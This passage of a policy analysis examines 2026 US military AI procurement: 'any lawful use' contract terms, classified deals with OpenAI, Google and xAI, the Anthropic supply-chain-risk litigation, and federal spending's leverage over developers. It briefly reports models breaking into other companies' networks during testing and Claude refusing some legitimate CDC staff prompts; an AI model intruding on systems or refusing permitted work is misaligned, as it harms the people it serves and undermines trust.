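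The 2025 agreements let OpenAI keep its usage restrictions. When it announced its award, the company said every use had to be consistent with its usage policies.

### The January 2026 directive

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to stop accepting such limits. His memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave the Pentagon's acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The department had not yet released that language when lawyers summarised the directive on LexBlog.

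Hegseth also set two "primary" criteria for choosing models. The first is speed. Vendors must be able to deliver their latest models to the military within 30 days of public release. The second is "objectivity", for which officials had 90 days to develop benchmarks. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called that deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. Neither criterion gives a developer credit for safety testing or for securing its model weights.

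The 30-day rule's clock starts when a model is released, so developers can test thoroughly beforehand without penalty. But the Pentagon's own testers would have at most a month before each new model reached the troops. Hegseth acknowledged this trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board could therefore waive a safety condition that existed only in Pentagon policy.

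### The deals for classified networks

Until February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems. The Pentagon then asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, and excluded the company after it refused. xAI accepted the standard, a defense official confirmed to Axios (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). OpenAI signed on 27 February, and Google followed on 27 April.

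On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the deals cover networks for secret data and for the most highly classified systems. Some companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. According to a *New York Times* story in the Miami Herald, the Pentagon said the companies it named that morning had agreed to "any lawful use". Oracle joined the list a few hours later.

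Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the aim was "diversity of supply", including open-source models for the first time. A supplier's restrictions are much harder to enforce on an open model, since the Pentagon can run and change its own copy.

Much less is known about the terms Google and xAI accepted than about OpenAI's. OpenAI published excerpts from its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's wording comes from press reports, including Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google confirmed that it had amended its contract and that the deal included access to its models through an API (a software connection), according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

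| | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful use" |
| Stated limits | Autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control; domestic surveillance; some other high-stakes decisions | Mass domestic surveillance; autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | None reported |
| Control of safety filters | OpenAI, by its own account | Google must help adjust them on request | Not reported |
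| Company staff | Engineers work alongside the military; OpenAI says safety researchers are also involved | Not reported for the classified deal | Not reported for the classified deal |
| Basis | Published excerpts, company statements and a redacted amendment | Press reports; Google confirmed the amendment and the API access | A defense official |

OpenAI's published limits depend heavily on existing law. The Pentagon may not use the system to independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy ...". This limit does not apply where none of those rules requires human control, and the Pentagon could loosen it by changing its own policy.

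OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not matter. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons when requiring the military to test such systems before deploying them, but the sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. An unpublished clause may tie the undated references to the policies in force at signing. Without one, the Pentagon could argue that its current policy applies.

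The surveillance limit is firmer, at least since the two sides added to it on 2 March. The new text forbids the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system to spy on Americans at home, including through personal data bought from commercial brokers. That is a real concession, because agencies can often buy such data legally. But the word "intentionally" and the opening phrase "consistent with applicable laws" still give government lawyers some room for interpretation.

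In its description of the deal, OpenAI promises more than the published wording does. One of its three "red lines" is that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons at all. OpenAI relies on engineering to close the gap. It says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and monitoring around a model, and that the model runs only in the cloud. Such a model cannot run on board a drone, but a weapon with a data link could still take instructions from it. The filters may therefore matter more, and they protect the red line only if OpenAI is free to keep them on.

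The Pentagon seems to have wanted fewer of these refusals. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that one of the released documents calls for versions of OpenAI's models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and dropped it when the company objected, and the Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains it. If OpenAI's account is right, a developer the Pentagon needed kept its safeguards by objecting.

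The released version of the February amendment confirms that OpenAI engineers will work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings". The Intercept describes their job as helping government staff set up and use the system. OpenAI also presents its cleared staff as a safeguard, but no public text gives them the power to stop anything.

Google gave up more control. Its contract reportedly states that the system should not be used for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). His criticism seems fair given the reported wording, especially since Google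 must help loosen its filters if the government asks. Google can still decline to build something, and in February it left a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, but it has much less say over how the military uses Gemini.

### Should the supplier or the government decide?

The Pentagon's argument starts from democratic accountability. Voters elect the president and Congress, who control the military, and officers who break the law can face punishment, but nobody elected the developers. During the February negotiations, Hegseth insisted that no supplier could dictate how the Pentagon uses the AI it buys, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Officials also argue that negotiating individual uses with a supplier would be unworkable, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into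 major dilemma* (2026). For example, a commander in the middle of an operation can hardly call a software company to ask whether its policy covers a new situation.

Some of the Pentagon's critics accept part of this. Khlaaf called it "a worrying development" that private companies get to make decisions in warfare, including those about guardrails, that are ultimately the state's responsibility.

But a supplier's refusal takes less power from elected officials than the argument implies, because the government can still buy from a rival, build its own system or ask Congress for a law. The appeal to lawfulness is also weaker when few laws apply. Congress had passed no new limits on military AI when Google signed, so some of the most important restraints are the Pentagon's own policies, which it can rewrite without asking voters or legislators.

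The best argument for letting a supplier refuse is that a developer has seen its model fail in testing and knows things about its reliability that a buyer does not. An aircraft maker that knows its wings will break above a certain speed should not certify the plane to fly faster, even if the customer is an air force with a legal right to try. OpenAI says it stayed out of classified work at first because it did not think its safeguards and systems were ready, and few people would say that decision usurped civilian control.

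OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other companies' computer networks during testing. Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the lawsuit over the contracts, pointed out that the same technology now informs military decisions.

The argument works well for fully autonomous weapons, because an error can kill people before anyone catches it, but badly for mass surveillance. A model may be very good at combing through millions of people's records, and those who object to that usually do so on moral or legal grounds, which better test scores would not address. A developer that wants to refuse surveillance work needs a different argument, such as a company's ordinary freedom to choose what it sells.

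Contracts also raise the question of who judges reliability. The Pentagon can test a model on its own missions, with data the developer may never see, and a developer that dislikes a use for other reasons could claim that its model is not ready. A contract could deal with both problems by listing the conditions in which the model has passed agreed tests and requiring new tests before anyone uses it outside them. The government would keep the final decision, and the developer would not have to vouch for untested uses.

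### The presidential memoranda

Presidents set the policy behind these contracts. In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, which made the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, the main government contact for voluntary testing of frontier models before and after release. The testing covered developers' models generally, and developers did not have to take part to win defense work.

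President Trump replaced the memorandum on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new policy covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It requires the AI they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" a system that the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

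There is a good reason for that rule, since a sudden shutdown during combat could get people killed. But it could interfere with safety work. Suppose a developer discovers that its model can be tricked into leaking operational plans. If the fix is a material change, the developer would need approval before installing it and could not switch the model off while it waited. The rule is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it runs and updates its own filters, because a filter that blocks a request prevents a use. The parties could solve this by agreeing in advance which updates the company may make.

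Under the memorandum, agency heads must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. The requirement also covers subcontractors, so a developer could not avoid it by selling through Palantir. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, but the agency head must report each one to the White House in writing. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) advises companies to expect the policy's main principles to become contract requirements.

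This rule is most obviously aimed at companies that try to limit how the government uses their products. But because the policy calls for reliable and controllable AI, an agency could in principle also use the rule against a developer that kept delivering unsafe models. The rule shows that the executive branch is willing to judge a supplier by its behaviour over time as well as by the product it offers.

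The memorandum did direct officials to draw up basic AI security practices and standard test methods for national security agencies by 3 October. It also directed them to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI, which could include joint red-teaming, help with vetting staff and better security at data centers. This help could improve security for all of a developer's models, but a careless developer can decline it and keep its contracts. The test methods are for the systems agencies use, so they are deployment-level safeguards unless an agency also requires developers to apply them before release.

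OMB's civilian safeguards for high-impact AI do not cover national security systems. The memorandum may narrow this gap, since Trump ordered a separate policy for those systems by 3 September and asked for it to match OMB's as far as appropriate.

### What Congress has required

The defense authorization act for 2026, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy, contains the clearest requirement on developers themselves. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys, covering risks such as insider threats, tampering and theft. It also provides for applying them to contractors through the defense procurement rules. Because the requirement is in a statute, Hegseth's board cannot waive it.

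The framework covers security, so it would not require a developer to check whether a new model helps with biological weapons. Congress dealt with testing separately. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* notes that the House and Senate committee versions of the act both called for cross-functional teams to manage, oversee and assess AI models. A developer might have to cooperate with these Pentagon teams, but they do not affect its own testing before release.

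### What secrecy hides

The public record may leave out important safety terms. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. Another heading refers to the "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement" of OpenAI's models for national security work. Outsiders can tell that the Pentagon ordered some testing, but not what the tests measure or what happens if a model fails. As of September, the government had not released the equivalent classified-network documents for Google and xAI, so the lack of an oversight section in their earlier papers is weak evidence that they have no such terms.

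The payments are also unclear. When the Pentagon announced the eight agreements in May, it did not disclose what it would pay, if anything, or when the models would be available. The public database shows almost no new money for OpenAI after its classified deal, which could mean that the work cost little, that the Pentagon had not yet paid, or that it is paying some other way. Hegseth's directive has a classified annex, and Trump ordered one for his memorandum.

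Even less is public about intelligence contracts. OpenAI says its agreement excludes Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA), which would need a new agreement. According to Breaking Defense, the NSA was using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model in May despite the administration's attempted ban. The NSA may have required strict protection for the model's weights, or it may have required nothing. A secret condition can bind the company that signs it, but it cannot encourage other developers to improve their practices, because they do not know what the government would reward.

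## Can a developer lose federal business because of its own safety restrictions?

Yes. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The D.C. Circuit has upheld that exclusion under one law, but a California court overturned a parallel exclusion under another. The dispute concerned two of Anthropic's usage restrictions, not how it tests its models or protects their weights.

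### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic had loosened its usage policy for them, and they could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

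The two restrictions were only contractual promises. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. Both restrictions were in force when the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and signed their agreement, which was worth up to $200 million.

The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written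 to address.

The Pentagon had practical worries about Anthropic's restrictions. Emil Michael, the chief technology officer who led its negotiations, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked the episode to Palantir and the capture of Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's summary of the later appeal ruling. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company tried to stop it. Still, an officer planning the next operation could reasonably wonder whether the company would object.

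On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that its products endanger national security systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that using the Act would have treated the company as essential to national security rather than a threat to it.

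Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that today's technology could not support some uses safely and reliably. He had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### From a social media post to a removal order

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, that ban would have stopped a defense contractor from using Claude to write its advertising.

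Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum from Michael dated the day before. Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company felt its red lines had been crossed. He wrote that the risk had grown as the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

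Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts.

### Two laws and two courts

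Hegseth had used two laws. The older one, section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, dates from a 2010 debate in Congress about attacks on military computer systems. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit to review the decision. Anthropic therefore sued there on 9 March, and in California the same day over section 3252 and the orders from Trump and Hegseth.

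Lin blocked all three actions on 26 March while she considered the California case. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation under the 2018 act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during an armed conflict. The final rulings had the same outcomes.

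| | Section 3252 | The 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The panel upheld the designation, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |
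| Reason for the exclusion | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Notice before exclusion | Required, because the Pentagon showed no urgency | Not required, because the Pentagon needed to move quickly |

### Does setting limits on a model "manipulate" it?

Much of the difference comes from the wording of the two laws. Lin held that section 3252 is "directed at covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions" about a contract. An adversary under that law is someone who might secretly sabotage a system, and a supplier does not become one by asking questions or negotiating stubbornly. Nothing in the record gave the Pentagon reason to expect such sabotage from Anthropic.

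She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress or the Pentagon's own rules required. He had to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not discuss any. The Pentagon's intelligence chief was supposed to assess the risk, but Michael did so instead, while negotiating the contract.

In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 act to cover anyone who may manipulate a product's design or operation to deny its function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic probably had noble intentions but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes him. He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law.

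Anthropic said that it has no back door or remote switch, and Judge Lin found that nobody disputed this. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, the company cannot change it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it. By late March the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might tamper with the next version.

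Katsas took that argument seriously. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A military customer does need updates, but every developer shapes its model's behaviour in training, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from other developers mainly in what it had refused to sign and what its leaders had said.

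Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In the 2018 act, "manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so she concluded that it must also mean an intentionally subversive and deceptive act. She did not think Congress meant to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" on how a customer uses a product. One judge had said at the May hearing that there was no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's discussions pointed to different threats.

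The majority's one good textual argument is that the 2018 act covers "any person", while the older law requires an adversary. That wording widens the range of people who can pose a risk, but it does not specify which of their acts count. On that question, Henderson's reading fits the rest of the list better.

The majority's reading could also extend beyond usage restrictions to how a model is trained. Many developers train their models to refuse some requests. Taken literally, the definition could cover a model trained not to help build biological weapons. An official would still have to find that the refusals created a significant risk to national security. That would be harder to show for this model than for one trained not to help hackers, which might also refuse to help with the military's own cyber operations.

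### Was the exclusion about speech or a contract term?

Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's speech about AI safety and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the speech caused the exclusion.

Katsas relied on the timeline, in a passage that Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes at length. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a large contract in 2025. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 calling for limits on AI weapons, and they acted only after he refused the contract term. Katsas thought Hegseth's post was mainly about that refusal, despite its insults about "virtue-signaling".

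The law professor Michael Dorf had made a related point in March in *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (Dorf on Law, 2026). He argued, with some caveats, that refusing to sell something for a use you find immoral can be principled without being speech. Employers with religious objections to covering contraception likewise relied mainly on a religious freedom statute rather than on free speech.

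Lin, by contrast, thought the same events showed Michael quietly trying to reach a deal while Hegseth made a public example of the company. She relied on Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's statements to the press among the reasons the company's risk level had risen. The government had to prove that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, and she found that it had not proved this.

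She also noted the government's concession to her that it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. If so, signing the all-lawful-uses term on 27 February would not have removed the risk that supposedly justified the designation. The government could answer that the refusal to sign destroyed its trust, but it would then have to explain why a supplier that openly refuses a term is more likely to cheat than one that accepts it.

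The timeline shows that Anthropic had not lost Pentagon business over its general advocacy before the contract talks failed. It explains much less about Trump's order to civilian agencies or Hegseth's ban on private dealings, neither of which helped the Pentagon obtain a usable model. Lin and the D.C. Circuit disagreed partly because Lin judged those actions together with the designation, while the D.C. Circuit had only the exclusion under the 2018 act to review. The rest of their disagreement is a real conflict over the same memorandum. Henderson did not reach the question because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

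The courts also split on whether the government should have let Anthropic respond before acting. Lin held that it should have, since Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief about remote access. She relied on an August ruling in which the D.C. Circuit had required earlier notice for Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". In Anthropic's case, the D.C. Circuit panel accepted that the Pentagon had needed to move quickly. It added that any error was harmless, because Anthropic got the supporting documents on 19 March, responded, and lost its request for reconsideration on 3 June. Under that reasoning, officials have little incentive to hear from a company before acting against it.

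### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company's petition argues that the panel gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice Congress required. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

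The petition was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare. But this petition has a better chance than most, because the panel was divided and the definition it adopted could affect any technology supplier.

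### What Anthropic can and cannot sell now

The Pentagon is barred from bringing Claude into its information systems, directly or through a contractor. The 180-day deadline for removing it passed in early September, but it is unclear how much of it has been removed. In April the administration was reportedly complying with Lin's injunction and still letting staff and contractors use Claude, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*.

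The label bars defense contractors from using Claude on their Pentagon contracts, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. They can still use it for other customers. The government admitted to Judge Lin that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning all business with Anthropic, and she struck down that order.

The position is less clear for a contractor that uses Claude as an ordinary office tool. The Justice Department told Lin that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The law firm Wiley reports this in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. But the designation still in force was made under the other law, so a cautious contractor would ask the Pentagon before relying on the Justice Department's assurance.

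Civilian agencies may buy Claude. Lin, the judge in the California case, found that Trump's directive was unlawful retaliation and held that Anthropic was entitled to an order stopping agencies from carrying it out. GSA signed a new agreement with the company in October. An agency can still choose another supplier for ordinary reasons, and Lin's ruling could change on appeal, since the government had already appealed the earlier injunction.

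### Does this make safety commitments costly?

Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". If she is right, a developer that wants federal work has a reason to avoid safety commitments it might later have to defend. Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that it merely declined a product whose terms it disliked.

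The reply is right that the government can choose its vendors. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may pick any AI vendor, and her ruling does not require it to buy from Anthropic. Anthropic's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that the government could decline to buy Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A developer that forbids a use should expect to lose customers who want that use, and no court has suggested that the government owes it compensation.

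But the government did far more than decline to buy a product. It told agencies with no military role to stop using Claude, tried to cut Anthropic off from every defense contractor, and gave the company a label that Congress created with saboteurs in mind. Customers outside the dispute also reacted. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it.

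Even the part that survives in court covers more than the two uses Anthropic forbade. The Pentagon also gave up Claude for intelligence analysis, logistics and routine office work, which the usage policy allowed. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining each possible use. A developer that forbids a few uses therefore cannot assume that it will lose only the business for those uses.

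The consequences for a developer also seem to depend on how it handles the disagreement. OpenAI accepted the all-lawful-purposes wording and still kept some limits in its classified agreement. Anthropic refused that wording outright and argued in public. Because Anthropic did both, its case cannot show what effect either would have had alone. Lin's reading of the record suggests that a quiet refusal might have led only to a lost contract.

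None of this was a penalty for developer-level safety practices. Hegseth did not call Anthropic's models unsafe or insecure at the February meeting, and the Pentagon did not object to the company testing for dangerous capabilities, securing its weights or accepting outside audits.

The closest the case comes to such practices is a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some staff prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. Yet the government's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident as a reason to distrust the company. Safeguards that a developer builds for the public can interfere with legitimate government work, and an official who already wants to exclude the developer can use that interference as a reason.

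The Pentagon's remaining argument is that a supplier could hide a harmful change in a new version of a model, but this is a reason to want more developer-level safety. Independent testing of every update and strict controls on who can alter the weights would reduce that danger with any supplier. An any-lawful-use term would not reduce it, because a developer that intended to tamper with its model could sign one too.

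## Is federal business large enough to change what a developer does?

Federal business can probably cover the cost of extra safety testing, but not the cost of repeatedly delaying releases. The largest frontier developers earn very little of their revenue from the government, but selling to it helps them win other customers, which may be worth more to them than the contracts.

### How much the government spends on AI

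Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, the most detailed public count of federal AI contracts, reports that agencies have committed $7.2 billion out of a potential $91.8 billion. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts 1,743 contracts, up from 961 in 2024, at only 28 of 441 federal agencies.

The contract data come from Leadership Connect, a company that compiles federal records. For the first paper in the series, Brookings selected contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. If the researchers still use that method, they will miss a chatbot that an agency recorded as a software subscription and include consulting contracts that merely mention AI.

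Other methods give different totals. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* reports $3.5 billion in AI spending over three years through Alliant 2, a single government-wide technology contract. Deltek found $231 million in AI spending through the GSA schedule over the same period. Brookings counted only $675 million in commitments under all AI contracts in 2024.

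Much of the gap between committed and potential money reflects how the Pentagon buys technology. Many of its big contracts spread their headline value over several years, sometimes a decade (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Pentagon accounts for 98.9% of the potential value in the Brookings data, which leaves about $1 billion for all other agencies. GSA's civilian contract terms therefore apply to a very small part of the market, at least by this count.

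Most of the money doesn't go directly to frontier developers either. Palantir and government contractors such as Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC have the largest totals, according to IBM. Some of these companies buy models from frontier developers, but the contract data don't show how much they pay.

### Federal sales and total revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). If all the federal commitments Brookings counted had gone to Anthropic, the total would have been less than half of that quarter's revenue.

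Fast-growing companies often report a run rate, which is their recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the company's run rate reached $80 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was approaching $50 billion at the end of September, according to FutureSearch, which counts only OpenAI's own share of sales made through partners. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of roughly $400 billion in 2025, most of it from advertising.

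| Company | Total revenue, per year | Known federal business |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nearly $50 billion (run rate) | $5.5 million committed under two defense agreements |
| Anthropic | About $80 billion (estimated run rate) | Over $500 million a year expected from the public sector before its exclusion |
| Google | Roughly $400 billion (all of Alphabet, 2025) | $2 million committed at the start of its Pentagon agreement |

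The federal figures are not directly comparable. Those for OpenAI and Google come from public records of particular agreements, so they leave out orders through GSA, sales through other contractors and anything classified. Anthropic's figure of $500 million is a forecast that its head of public sector gave in court in March, and it may include state and local customers. It was then between 2% and 3% of the company's annualized revenue, and would be about 0.6% at the October rate.

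### When does a developer comply?

A developer that cares only about profit will accept a condition if

F + I > C + D

where:

- F is the profit on federal sales that the developer would lose by refusing.
- I is the value of the indirect benefits, such as profit from contractors who need a model they can use in government work.
- C is the direct cost of complying, including extra testing, auditors and security staff. It excludes anything the developer would do anyway.
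- D is the profit the developer loses because complying delays its releases.

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements had $200 million ceilings. If the Pentagon spends a developer's full $200 million evenly over two years, and the developer keeps half of that revenue after paying to run the model, F is $50 million a year. If extra tests and audits cost $20 million a year and delay nothing, complying leaves the developer $30 million a year ahead, so it would comply even without indirect benefits.

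F depends on the profit from an additional sale, assumed here to be 50%. Frontier developers' overall margins are much lower, but they include the cost of training new models, which hardly changes when one more customer signs up. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, about 8% of revenue, and a loss of $567 million in the third.

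The assumption that the Pentagon spends the whole ceiling matters more. HigherGov shows that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million to OpenAI's agreement by March 2026. If it never spent more than that, the developer would make $1 million over two years and pay $40 million to comply. The developer would refuse unless the indirect benefits were worth at least $39 million.

### The cost of a one-month delay

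Suppose instead that the condition requires a new round of testing that delays a major model by a month. At a run rate of $80 billion, a company takes in about $6.7 billion a month. It would not lose all of that, because customers would keep using its older models. Assume the new model would have raised monthly revenue by 5%, a little less than the average monthly growth in Anthropic's run rate between July and October. The delay would cost $333 million in revenue, or $167 million in profit at the same 50% margin.

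One month's delay would therefore cost more than the $100 million profit from the entire two-year agreement. For a company with OpenAI's run rate, the same delay would cost about $104 million, roughly as much as the agreement could earn. These comparisons hold at any profit margin, as long as it is the same for federal and other customers.

The federal share of a developer's revenue therefore indicates the government's influence better than the size of any contract. Under these assumptions, a developer can afford one such delay a year if federal sales supply at least 0.4% of its revenue (5% divided by 12 months). At Anthropic's current size, its expected public-sector revenue of $500 million would have covered one delay but not two. Frontier developers often release several important models a year, so a condition that delayed each one would quickly become too expensive.

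Delays cost much more if customers leave and don't come back. If a rival won that 5% of revenue and kept it for a year, federal business would have to make up 5% of the developer's revenue to offset the loss. No frontier developer is known to be close to that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models lagged behind rivals'. Revenue still grew by 47% that quarter, so falling behind for a while need not do severe damage.

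A developer loses less business from a delay if its rivals are delayed too, because customers then have fewer newer models to switch to. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Anthropic would find it easier to accept a condition that covered every large federal supplier than one written only into its own contract.

### Why cheap licences weaken the reward

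GSA's first deals charged each agency $1 or less, so F was probably negative. Every question an employee asks uses computing power, so a developer that lost those customers would have saved money in the short run.

Agencies now pay for what they use, but the direct reward may still be small. If running the model costs half the normal price, as the example assumed, OpenAI's 50% federal discount leaves it no profit. Actual costs may be lower, and big commercial customers negotiate discounts too, but a dollar of federal revenue is probably still worth less to the developer than a dollar from an ordinary customer.

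Developers may accept these prices because they expect employees to get used to their products. GSA counts $1.4 billion in savings from its AI deals. That figure overstates what developers gave up, because agencies would have bought far less at full price. But it shows several companies were willing to give away a lot of product in the hope of selling more later.

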